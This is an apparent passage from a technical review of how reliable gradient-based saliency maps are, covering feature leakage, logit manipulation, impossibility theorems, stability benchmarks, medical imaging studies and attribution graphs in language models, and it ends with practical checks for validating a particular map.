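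A saliency map that doesn't depend on the network's weights doesn't change during training, so it has converged before training starts. High similarity between the unsigned maps of two checkpoints therefore means little unless we also compare them with the maps of a network with random weights.

A map must pass the randomisation test to explain what a network learned, but passing isn't enough. It shows only that the map depends on the weights, and a printout of the first layer's weights would also pass.

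Plain gradients also pass a test in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017). The test compares two networks, one that receives images with black stored as 0 and white as 1, and one that receives them with black as −1 and white as 0. The first-layer biases are set so that both networks give the same output for every picture. Their gradient maps are identical, but their gradient-times-input maps differ, because pixels stored as 0 always score 0, and those pixels are black in one encoding and white in the other. Integrated Gradients has the same problem if the baseline is all zeros, but not if it is a black image in both encodings.

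### Data with a known answer

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the usual way of reading a map, in which pixels with larger gradients matter more. Their method, DiffROAR, ranks the pixels of each image by the size of their gradient and creates two new datasets. One keeps the top $k$ percent of the pixels and blacks out the rest, and the other does the same with the bottom $k$ percent. They train a new network on each dataset and compare the test accuracies:

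$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k)$$

Without retraining, the network might fail on partly blacked-out images simply because it has never seen any. A random ranking scores 0 on average.

With ordinary training, the results depended on the data and the architecture. A small fully connected network scored above 0 at every $k$ below 100% on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, but mostly did no better than a random ranking on Fashion-MNIST. ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet scored below 0 whenever $k$ was less than 40%, which means a new network learned more from the pixels with the smallest gradients than from those with the largest.

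Adversarially trained networks scored above 0 on all four datasets, and their scores rose with the strength of the attack used in training. On SVHN with $k = 10\%$, they scored roughly 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the ordinary network.

The poor scores are unlikely to be due to too little training. Shah and colleagues trained for up to 500 epochs and stopped earlier only if the training loss fell below 0.001. They also found no correlation between gradients before and after training, so the maps did not simply carry over from the initial weights.

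But DiffROAR measures what a new network can learn from the pixels, and the original network might have used different pixels. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they have to assume both networks learn the same features. The method also fails when every pixel carries the same information, because then even a faithful ranking can't score above 0.

To avoid these problems, they built a dataset called BlockMNIST, in which they knew where the information was. Each image consists of two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other contains a patch of lines that is the same in every image. Networks reached 99.99% test accuracy on this data, and blacking out the patch changed almost none of their answers. Yet the maps of ordinary networks highlighted the patch as well as the digit, while those of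 adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

When Shah and colleagues put the digit in the top block of every image, the maps of ordinary networks highlighted only the digit. This suggests that the maps had highlighted the patch because its block contained the digit in other images. This feature leakage, which also occurs in the two-pixel network $\mathrm{ReLU}(p) - \mathrm{ReLU}(q)$, affected Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Guided Backprop and occlusion too. Occlusion covers small squares of the image and measures how much the output changes.

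A leaked map is still a correct derivative, because faintly drawing part of a digit over the patch could change the network's score. It misleads people only if they think it shows which parts of the existing image led to the decision, but that is how people usually read it.

### Do the training images explain the leakage?

The formula for a settled map as a sum of training images suggests a cause. An image with its digit at the top can contribute to the map of an image with its digit at the bottom if some hidden unit is on for both. A simplified dataset in Shah and colleagues' theoretical analysis allows an exact check of this.

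In the simplest version of the dataset, each image has ten pixels. One of the first five has the value of the label, +1 or −1, and all the others are 0. Shah and colleagues proved that an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network has a maximum-margin classifier whose map gives the first five pixels the same score and the other five a score of 0. So the map doesn't show which of the first five pixels holds the label in a particular image.

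Their proof constructs this classifier from two kinds of hidden unit. If $z = (1,1,1,1,1,0,0,0,0,0)$, the output is, up to a constant factor,

$$\Phi(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z \cdot x + 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z \cdot x + 1)$$

At least one of the two units is on for every image. The gradient is $z$ if one is on and $2z$ if both are, so the normalised map is the same for all images.

The formula gives the same answer. The proof assigns equal weight to ten training images, one for each combination of informative position and label. The formula multiplies each image by its label, which turns a −1 into a +1, so each of the five informative positions receives the same total. The other positions receive nothing, and the sum is a multiple of $z$. The biases don't affect this, because a first-layer bias acts like an extra input that always equals 1. Every training image lies on a kink of one of the two units.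 The KKT conditions hold if that unit's slope at the kink is 2/3, which is within the permitted range of 0 to 1. (This check is a calculation from Shah and colleagues' construction. They don't use the formula themselves.)

The formula fully explains the leakage in this example, but leakage isn't inevitable. If two images have different signal positions and no unit switches on for both, neither image contributes to the other's map. Shah and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training leads to a classifier of this kind, in which each unit has a negative bias and switches on only for a strong signal at its own position. The map then highlights the one pixel that matters. They could not prove the conjecture, but the adversarially trained networks in their experiments had mostly negative biases, and the networks' maps highlighted the correct pixel.

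The theorem about ordinary training is also incomplete. It proves that a maximum-margin classifier with a leaky map exists, but not that training finds it. In practice, though, ordinary networks with 10,000 hidden units gave all five positions equal scores.

Leakage doesn't obviously explain the ResNets' negative DiffROAR scores. Giving high scores to uninformative pixels should make a ranking less useful, but it is unclear why it would make the ranking worse than random.

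### Changing a map without changing any probability

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed that someone can change a logit's map at will without affecting the network's predictions. Take any function $h(x)$ of the image and add it to every logit, so that $\tilde{S}_c = S_c + h$. Then

$$\tilde{P}_c = \frac{e^{S_c + h}}{\sum_j e^{S_j + h}} = \frac{e^h\, e^{S_c}}{e^h \sum_j e^{S_j}} = P_c$$

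$$\nabla_x \tilde{S}_c = \nabla_x S_c + \nabla_x h$$

The probabilities stay exactly the same, but the input gradient of every logit changes by $\nabla_x h$, which can be anything.

For example, suppose a network has two input pixels, $p$ and $q$, a cat logit of $3p$ and a dog logit of $q$. Adding $10q - 3p$ to both logits gives a cat logit of $10q$ and a dog logit of $11q - 3p$. The cat map changes from (3, 0) to (0, 10), so it now highlights $q$ instead of $p$, although the network's probabilities stay the same for every image.

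The difference between two logits is immune to this change, because $h$ cancels:

$$\nabla_x(\tilde{S}_c - \tilde{S}_k) = \nabla_x(S_c - S_k)$$

In the example, the gradient of the cat logit minus the dog logit is (3, −1) both before and after the change. The gradients of the probabilities and of the loss also stay the same. The problem doesn't affect the directional convergence theorem either, because the theorem concerns two-class networks with a single output, which corresponds to the difference between two logits.

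*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the manipulation on VGG19, a classifier trained on ImageNet. After the manipulation, heatmaps of the logits highlighted the upper left corner of the image, whatever the image's class, while heatmaps of the probabilities did not change.

Ordinary training could also add the same function to every logit. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) warns that two training runs might produce the same probabilities but very different logit maps. However, a short calculation suggests that this shared function disappears from the normalised logits in the limit of long training. In most classifiers, the last layer has a separate weight vector for each class. The cross-entropy loss moves these vectors by amounts that add up to zero, so gradient flow leaves their average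 unchanged. In a homogeneous network the weights grow without bound, so after normalisation this average shrinks to zero. The normalised logits then add up to zero for every image, and the gradient of each logit is the average of the gradients of its differences from all the logits. Weight decay shrinks the average vector directly. Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately and does not keep the average exactly fixed, so the argument may not apply to it.

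Even the gradients of logit differences can be manipulated. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding a small, fast oscillation to an output barely changes its value but can change its gradient a lot.

Since the probabilities don't determine the logit maps, Srinivas and Fleuret asked why these maps look structured. They suggest treating each logit as the logarithm of an unnormalised probability density, which describes how typical an image is of its class. The gradient of the logit then shows which changes would make the image more typical. To test this, they trained ResNets on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, so that the networks' implied densities matched the data to different degrees. They then replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients and measured how well each network kept its accuracy. Networks whose densities matched the data better kept their accuracy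 better, but the training that improved the match reduced accuracy on intact images from 78.0% to 72.2%.

In a second experiment, Srinivas and Fleuret used maps from different networks to choose which pixels to replace in images given to the standard network. The standard network stayed more accurate when the pixels were chosen using the better-matched network's maps than when they were chosen using its own. Srinivas and Fleuret count this in favour of the better-matched network's maps. But those maps contain no information about the standard network's weights, so the test may measure how well a map finds the object in the picture more than how well it explains how a specific network classifies it.

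A saliency map is incomplete unless it is labeled with the output it explains, because logits and probabilities can have different maps. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that the performance of gradient methods varies considerably between the two.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some saliency methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a network responds to changes in its input. Their theorems apply to methods with two properties:

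- A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output for the image and the average output for a chosen baseline.
- A method is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM are not complete, so the theorems do not cover them.

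In one dimension, with a baseline of 0, the Integrated Gradients score at $x = 1$ is $f(1) - f(0)$. The score is 1 if $f$ rises steadily from 0 to 1, and it is also 1 if $f$ rises from 0 to 2 at $x = 0.5$ and then falls steadily to 1. The score therefore doesn't show whether a small increase in $x$ would raise or lower the output. The gradient at $x = 1$ does, because it is 1 in the first case and −2 in the second.

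The main theorem generalises this example. Suppose a person uses a feature's score to decide between two hypotheses, such as that raising the feature increases the output or that raising it decreases the output. Bilodeau and colleagues add up the worst-case probabilities of being right under each hypothesis, which gives 2 for a perfect test and 1 for a coin toss. They proved that this sum cannot exceed 1 for any test based on a complete and linear method, if the class of possible networks is rich enough and the baseline includes inputs outside the range of changes in question. Ordinary ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the first condition.

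This worst-case result doesn't show how often the methods fail on networks that people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied an average case with the simple functions $ax^n - x$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. For certain baselines, the sign of a complete and linear score at $x = 1$ disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

For plain gradients, they proved that if the change in a feature is small enough, the gradient reliably separates features with a negligible effect on the output from those with more than twice that effect. This supports the main defence of gradient maps, which is that the maps correctly measure local sensitivity. But the theorem doesn't specify in advance how small the change must be.

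Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and tested whether each method's scores predicted the effect on the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing almost everywhere. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method was close to guessing.

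The results were similar for changes between 1% and 50% of a feature's range. With smaller changes, the effect on the output was sometimes too small for the computer's numerical precision to register. The changes for which gradients are guaranteed to work may therefore be too small to matter to someone interpreting a picture.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question, such as whether the network responds to a ten-pixel watermark, and answering it by running the network on many altered inputs. If each pixel can vary by 5% and the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a change of more than 1% in the output with over 90% probability and no false alarms.

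### Training networks to have better maps

If a gradient map accurately measures an unhelpful kind of sensitivity, changing the network may help more than changing the method. The BlockMNIST results suggest that adversarial training is a helpful change, but Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi found in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (March 2026) that it also has a drawback.

They compared ordinary and adversarial training on three datasets. For the measures of map quality, they used 1,000 test images per dataset that all the networks classified correctly. The table gives the values for ordinary training, then for adversarial training, with plain gradient maps:

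| | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89.9% → 79.9% | 90.9% → 80.5% | 96.3% → 70.8% |
| Sparsity (higher = fewer bright pixels) | 0.54 → 0.74 | 0.49 → 0.68 | 0.51 → 0.53 |
| Output-side instability (lower is better) | 11.03 → 13.12 | 2.33 → 2.55 | 2.74 → 2.88 |
| Faithfulness (higher is better) | 0.22 → 0.21 | 0.20 → 0.23 | 0.13 → 0.13 |

Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training made the maps sparser and more stable when they added noise to the images. But it worsened output-side stability, which is measured by the ratio of the change in the map to the change in the logits. This trade-off may come partly from the measure. Adversarial training is meant to make the output less sensitive to small changes in the image. If the logits change less, the ratio can rise even if the map is no less stable.

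Adversarial training hardly changed the faithfulness score, which measures how much accuracy falls when the highest-scoring pixels are removed, whereas Shah and colleagues found large gains with DiffROAR. Because the two tests gave different estimates of the benefit, the evidence that adversarial training makes maps more faithful is strongest for BlockMNIST, where the correct answer is known.

To reduce the instability, Bhusal and colleagues added a step to adversarial training that blurs the features in an early layer. This lowered output-side instability to 11.77 on Fashion-MNIST and 2.77 on Imagenette, but the drop on CIFAR-10, to 2.54, was small. On Imagenette, faithfulness rose to 0.19, but accuracy fell further, to 66.6%.

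They also asked 65 graduate students to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the maps gave enough information to understand the decision. The average rating was 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with blurring. These ratings measure how convincing people find the maps, but edge detectors can produce convincing pictures too.

A better saliency map has not necessarily stopped changing. Wei and colleagues found that the features behind an adversarially trained network's logits changed substantially after the network had reached its greatest robustness.

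### Stability under changes to the image

Many papers call a map stable if it changes little when the image changes slightly. This differs from convergence during training. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) also distinguishes this stability from prediction robustness, in which the network's answer stays the same under small changes to the image.

A map can have all these kinds of stability and still mislead. In the same two-pixel network, when both pixels of an image are positive, small changes to the image don't alter the settled map. Yet the map gives a faint pixel as much weight as a bright one.

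*Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (FASS; Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, April 2026) is a benchmark for how stable saliency maps are when the image changes. The researchers rotated images by 15 degrees, shifted them by 20 pixels, brightened them, added noise or compressed them. They compared two maps only if the network gave the same answer before and after the change, since a different answer might itself change a faithful map.

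The FASS score averages three measures: structural similarity, rank correlation rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the overlap between the 100 highest-scoring entries. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM scored 0.72, Integrated Gradients 0.46, GradientSHAP (an approximation to SHAP that uses gradients) 0.43 and LIME 0.33. The benchmark did not include plain gradients. Two unrelated maps get about 0.5 for the rescaled rank correlation, which adds 0.17 to the average, so these scores should be compared with a chance level.

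Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar state that FASS does not measure faithfulness and can even penalise it when images are rotated. If rotation moves an object, a faithful map should highlight the object's new position. But FASS compares the two maps pixel by pixel without undoing the rotation, so a map that stayed in place would score higher. This favours Grad-CAM, because its coarse grid hides small movements.

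Some of the scores are also based on very few images, because the answer stayed the same for only 0.1% of shifted images, 0.8% of brightened ones and 1.0% of compressed ones, averaged over all networks and datasets. The reported rates are also inconsistent, because the paper gives an average of 63% for ImageNet, but the highest rates for the five types of change average only 41%.

Some of the datasets also had classes that the networks had not learned. For COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar gave each ImageNet classifier a new last layer for 80 classes but did no further training, which would leave that layer random. The four methods still ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. As with Guided Backprop in the randomisation test, a method's stability may therefore be weak evidence of what the network has learned.

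## How people use saliency maps to explain decisions

How stable a saliency map has to be depends on what someone wants to learn from it. A doctor who asks why a hospital's network flagged one scan is asking about a network whose weights are fixed, so it doesn't matter whether more training would have changed the map. An engineer who wants an explanation from one checkpoint to hold for a later one needs the map to converge during training. A scientist who uses a classifier to learn about cells or people needs networks with other seeds and architectures to give the same map.

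### Finding shortcuts in image classifiers

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. OSCAR, the method in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, tests whether a classifier relies on cues to a person's sex. In one experiment, the researchers trained a network to recognise blond hair in 10,000 photographs of celebrities. All but 50 showed either a blond woman or a man who wasn't blond, so the network could do well in training by recognising women.

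For comparison, they trained a second network to recognise hair colour, using a more balanced set of photographs, and a third to recognise gender. They divided each Grad-CAM map into a grid, ranked the regions by average score, and took each region's median rank over the test photographs to get one list of ranks per network.

Two networks may both rank the middle of the face highly for innocent reasons, so similar lists don't prove a shortcut. OSCAR therefore fits the ranks of the audited network and the gender network to those of the balanced network, and correlates what is left over:

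$$\rho = \mathrm{corr}(e_{\text{audited}},\, e_{\text{gender}})$$

If the chin ranks 40th for the balanced network but 5th for the audited network and 3rd for the gender network, that counts as evidence of a shortcut. The correlation was 0.85 to 0.97 for the photographs. It was 0.76 to 0.92 for chest X-rays and 0.89 for brain scans, where the researchers had linked disease to sex in a similar way.

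To check this result, they weakened the shortcut by adding blond men and dark-haired women to the training set, and the correlation fell as they added more. They also scaled down the last layer's features where OSCAR's map pointed to gender and scaled up those where it pointed to hair. In a ResNet50, accuracy on the lowest-scoring of the four groups rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. When they shuffled the same scaling factors to other places, it averaged 21.1%.

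On chest X-rays, the same intervention raised worst-group accuracy by about 4 percentage points in one network and lowered it by 1 in another, so the evidence that OSCAR found the regions responsible is much weaker for X-rays. The researchers suggest that the cues to sex are spread across the whole X-ray and that the disease has no fixed position.

The audited network is fixed, so its maps don't need to be stable. But the verdict also depends on two comparison networks, and retraining them shouldn't change it. OSCAR's correlations are stable across seeds, probably because OSCAR ranks whole regions over a whole dataset, which averages out much of the noise in single maps.

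### Tracing a decision to pixels of training images

A map of a test image can't highlight a cue that is missing from it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* demonstrates this with a network that tells sheep from cows. The researchers put a red square in the corner of the training images of sheep, but not in the test images. The network then often mistook sheep for cows. Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the sheep in these images, which didn't reveal that the missing square caused the errors.

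Their method looks for the cause in the training images. It first measures whether a training step on image $i$ would help or harm the network's answer for test image $j$, using the parameter gradients of the two images' losses:

$$S(x_i, x_j) = \cos\big(\nabla_W \ell_i,\ \nabla_W \ell_j\big)$$

It then takes the derivative of $S$ with respect to the pixels of training image $i$, which gives a saliency map of the training image specific to one test image. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and their maps highlighted the square. In another case, a network mistook a sheep for a dog. The two most harmful training images were one of a Dalmatian and one of a dog next to a sheep, with the dog highlighted.

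To check the maps, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of training and test images from CIFAR-10. For each pair, they kept the highest-scoring 20% of the training image's pixels, replaced the rest with the average colour, and took one training step on the result. The loss on the test image fell by 0.078 on average. When they kept random pixels instead, it rose by 0.083. However, the network had not yet seen these training images, so the test measures what it would learn from them next, which may differ from what it had already learned.

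Another reason for caution is that the maps would be identical before and after training in a two-class linear classifier. The parameter gradient of an example in such a classifier is a multiple of the example, so $S$ depends only on the two images and their labels. In a deep network, the weights do affect $S$. The researchers chose this score partly because it had passed a randomisation test in earlier work, but that test did not cover the pixel maps.

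Explaining a single mistake in this way requires only the final weights. Someone who wants to remove harmful images and retrain also needs agreement across seeds, because the same images must be harmful in the next run.

### Locating disease on chest X-rays

Medical researchers often use saliency maps to show where a disease is. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight kinds of map on X-rays of collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) and of pneumonia. They compared the maps of two separately trained Inception V3 networks, and of an Inception V3 and a DenseNet-121. As a standard, they also retrained networks whose only task is to locate the abnormality: U-Net, which outlines it, and RetinaNet, which draws a box around it. The table gives the structural similarity (SSIM) of the results:

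| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| XRAI, same architecture | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| XRAI, different architectures | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| SmoothGrad, same architecture | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| U-Net or RetinaNet, retrained | 0.98 | 0.80 |

XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels, was the most repeatable of the eight saliency methods, and SmoothGrad was the least. All the classifiers started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, so saliency maps from networks trained from scratch might agree even less.

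Arun and colleagues also measured how well the maps located the disease, on a scale where 1 means every abnormal pixel scores higher than every normal one. XRAI scored 0.22 for pneumothorax and 0.52 for pneumonia. A fixed picture of the abnormality's average position in earlier patients scored 0.14 and 0.47 without using the patient's X-ray. None of the other seven methods did significantly better than this picture on either dataset. U-Net scored 0.40 and RetinaNet 0.60.

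XRAI had a different weakness. After Arun and colleagues randomised all the network's weights, XRAI's maps still resembled the originals more than the maps of two different patients usually resemble each other. Some of its repeatability may come from the X-ray itself rather than from what the network learned. Guided Backprop passed this test, although it had failed the one by Adebayo and colleagues. Chest X-rays look much alike, so maps of different patients may be similar enough to make the test easy to pass.

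A disease's location doesn't depend on which network is trained, so saliency maps used to find it need to agree across seeds and architectures. *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* (2025) later found the same problem on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. Over five runs that differed only in their initial weights, the overlap between saliency maps and the regions experts marked varied substantially. For users who want the location, Arun and colleagues recommend training a network to find the disease directly, though this requires training images with the disease outlined or boxed.

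### Flagging wrong diagnoses

A doctor might hope that a map will reveal a mistake, for example because the bright area lies outside the chest. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on X-rays from one American hospital. They tested both there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi, on 303,768 decisions per network. For each map they calculated

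$$E = \frac{\text{share of the map's total score inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}$$

If the chest covers 60% of the image and receives 90% of the score, $E$ is 1.5. The median $E$ for the DenseNet's Grad-CAM maps was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and wrong diagnoses.

Chapagai and colleagues measured how well $E$ separates correct from incorrect predictions using the AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Among findings that the DenseNet reported as present, $E$ scored 0.48 at the original hospital. The network's confidence, measured as the distance of its output from the decision threshold, scored 0.65. Adding $E$ to a detector based on confidence did not meaningfully improve it at any site, and the data rule out a gain of more than 0.011.

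In Hanoi, adding $E$ lowered the DenseNet's detector score by 0.023. At the original hospital, maps concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors after accounting for confidence, but in Hanoi they were associated with fewer. Chapagai and colleagues think much of this reversal comes from a different mix of diseases. They trained only one network of each kind, so another DenseNet might not show it.

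They give a reason why a wrong diagnosis can have a convincing map. The DenseNet averages its last feature grid over all positions and then applies a linear layer. Before negative values are set to zero, its Grad-CAM map $M_c$ for class $c$ satisfies, up to a constant factor,

$$\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v) = HW\,(S_c - b_c)$$

where $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the grid and $b_c$ is the bias of the last layer. With a 10 by 10 grid and a logit 2 above the bias, the cells always add up to 200, wherever the bright ones are. The map therefore spreads out the same evidence that produced the logit. A confident false alarm needs strong evidence, and in these networks that evidence usually lay in the chest too.

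For this use, the relation between maps and errors must carry over from one hospital to another. Neither convergence nor agreement across seeds would ensure that, because the network's weights are fixed here. Chapagai and colleagues recommend monitoring confidence instead of maps. In Hanoi, keeping only the more confident half of the DenseNet's positive findings lowered the share of false alarms from 57% to 42%. Keeping the half with the highest $E$ lowered it to 50%.

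### Learning about people from a classifier

Howard and colleagues could compare the map of their elliptic-curve classifier with a pattern that number theorists already knew. Scientists usually have no known pattern to compare with. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* studied which parts of an AI-generated image make people judge it as authentic. The researchers froze the weights of six networks already trained on other images, then trained a small network on top of each to predict people's ratings, using ten seeds per architecture.

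Grad-CAM maps agreed strongly across seeds, with average correlations of 0.78 to 0.99. This agreement is less impressive because the frozen layers were identical in all ten runs and only the small network on top could differ. Correlations between architectures were much lower. With a method that covers parts of the image and measures the effect on the output, they were close to zero for every pair except the two VGG networks, which reached 0.35.

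The VGG networks also had some of the most repeatable maps, with a correlation of 0.99 across seeds. But they predicted authenticity only by tracking image quality, which people's authenticity ratings closely follow. After the researchers removed the effect of quality, the VGG predictions had almost no relation to the ratings (a correlation of 0.01 to 0.03). A scientist who only compared maps across seeds would have missed this problem because the maps were so stable.

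Averaging the predictions of all 60 networks raised their correlation with people's ratings to 0.73, from 0.64 for the best single architecture. The researchers could draw maps for this ensemble, though each one took several hours. They still regard such maps as weak evidence about how people make their judgements.

### Scoring words and features in language models

Gradient times input can score the words of a text, as in Dhayalkar's study of film reviews. Recent work applies the same product to features inside a language model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, first trained a second network, a transcoder, to imitate parts of the model. A transcoder describes each step of the computation with a small number of active features, many of which correspond to something recognisable, such as a word or the last digit of a number. Ameisen and colleagues then held fixed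 how the model distributes its attention over the text and how it rescales its activations. This makes the effect of one feature on another linear, and its size is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial a_s}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the earlier feature and $h_t$ is the total input to the later one. Since everything is linear, the effects on a feature add up exactly to its input. An attribution graph collects these effects for one prompt, from the words to the logit of the next token.

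For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activity of features for a number ending in 6. The paths for size stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. Similar experiments on other prompts mostly agreed with the graphs. Anthropic has since released a library that other researchers can use to draw such graphs.

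The graphs leave out some of the computation. In one example, a smaller model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", but the graph showed almost no influence from the word "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word matters mainly by changing where the model attends, which the method holds fixed.

Features that switch on or off cause a problem similar to kinks in a ReLU network. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied sparse autoencoders (which are related to transcoders) that keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. Removing one feature changed which features the next layer kept in 74% to 89% of cases, but a standard attribution graph assumes that this selection stays the same. For one pair of layers, the graph's median prediction error was 74% of the size of the true change, and updating the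 selection reduced it to 12%. Yet when Li put the more accurate features back into the model, they predicted the change in its output less well.

The language model's weights are fixed, so explaining one of its answers doesn't require convergence. But the transcoder has its own random seed, so two people who study the same model can get different features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their seed. In most settings, more than half of the features that both transcoders found were copies of single neurons in the language model. Li found that much of an attribution graph also disappears when it is transferred between autoencoders with different seeds. *ADAG* (2026) avoids this source of variation by drawing its graphs between the model's own neurons.

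A graph also depends on the output it is meant to explain. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) compared graphs for the next token with graphs for a probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept such as toxicity from the model's activations. In the language model Gemma 2 2B, removing the features that appeared only in the toxicity graph cut the probe's score from 103 to 41 without changing the next token. Removing those that appeared only in the token graph changed the token every time but hardly affected the score. The two sets of features were less separate for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features also changed the token in 25% of cases. A graph of the next token can therefore leave out how a model recognised a toxic sentence before answering it politely.

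### Checks for a particular map

Someone who wants to reuse an explanation after further training should compare distant checkpoints. Three checkpoints, saved after 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 steps and all before the learning rate drops, are enough for a first look. If the first and last maps are much less similar to each other than either neighbouring pair is, the map is probably still drifting. If the network has been deployed, the map must come from the exact weights in use. Chapagai and colleagues trained a DenseNet for 12 epochs but kept the version from epoch 7, which had the highest validation score, so a map from the end of training would explain a different network.

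A user who wants to support a claim about the world with saliency maps should retrain the network with several seeds. Five networks give ten pairs of maps to compare. The runs should vary in everything that could reasonably have been different, including the initial weights, the order of the data and, if possible, the architecture. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) criticises a method for training sparse autoencoders that seemed very stable across seeds. All its runs had started from identical features, so their agreement didn't show that training had brought them together. Fine-tuned image classifiers have the same problem if they all start from one pretrained network. It also helps to compare the maps of different images in a single network, as Black and colleagues did for their baseline, to see whether the agreement is specific to one image.

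When classes compete through a softmax, the map should show the difference between two logits, since a pattern shared by all the logits has no effect on the probabilities. Using the difference also narrows the question to why the model favors one class over another. In another of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". Features for sport in general raise the logits of both "basketball" and "football", so they would largely cancel in the difference, while the features for Michael Jordan would remain. Many medical classifiers give each disease a separate yes-or-no output. Each probability then fully determines its logit, so a map of that single logit doesn't have this problem.

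Finally, the user can change a highlighted region and see whether the output changes. To judge the size of the effect, the user should also make the same change to random regions of the same size and shape. A region chosen at random would have a larger effect than 19 others only 5% of the time. Repeating the test with a blur, an average colour and a patch from another image helps show whether the network is reacting to the replacement rather than to the loss of the original region.

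A signed gradient map allows a more exact test. If $g$ is the gradient of the logit difference, changing each pixel $i$ by a small amount $\delta_i$ should change that difference by about

$$\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

Suppose the map predicts that darkening a region slightly will lower the difference by 0.5, and it actually falls by 0.48. The map is accurate for changes of that size, and the user can increase the change until the prediction fails. If it fails long before the whole region is blanked out, the user can't tell from the map whether the region was necessary for the decision.

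Adding a suspected shortcut to an image can be more informative than removing anything from it. The test images of sheep had no red square to cover up, but pasting one in would show directly whether the network's answer changes from "cow" to "sheep".
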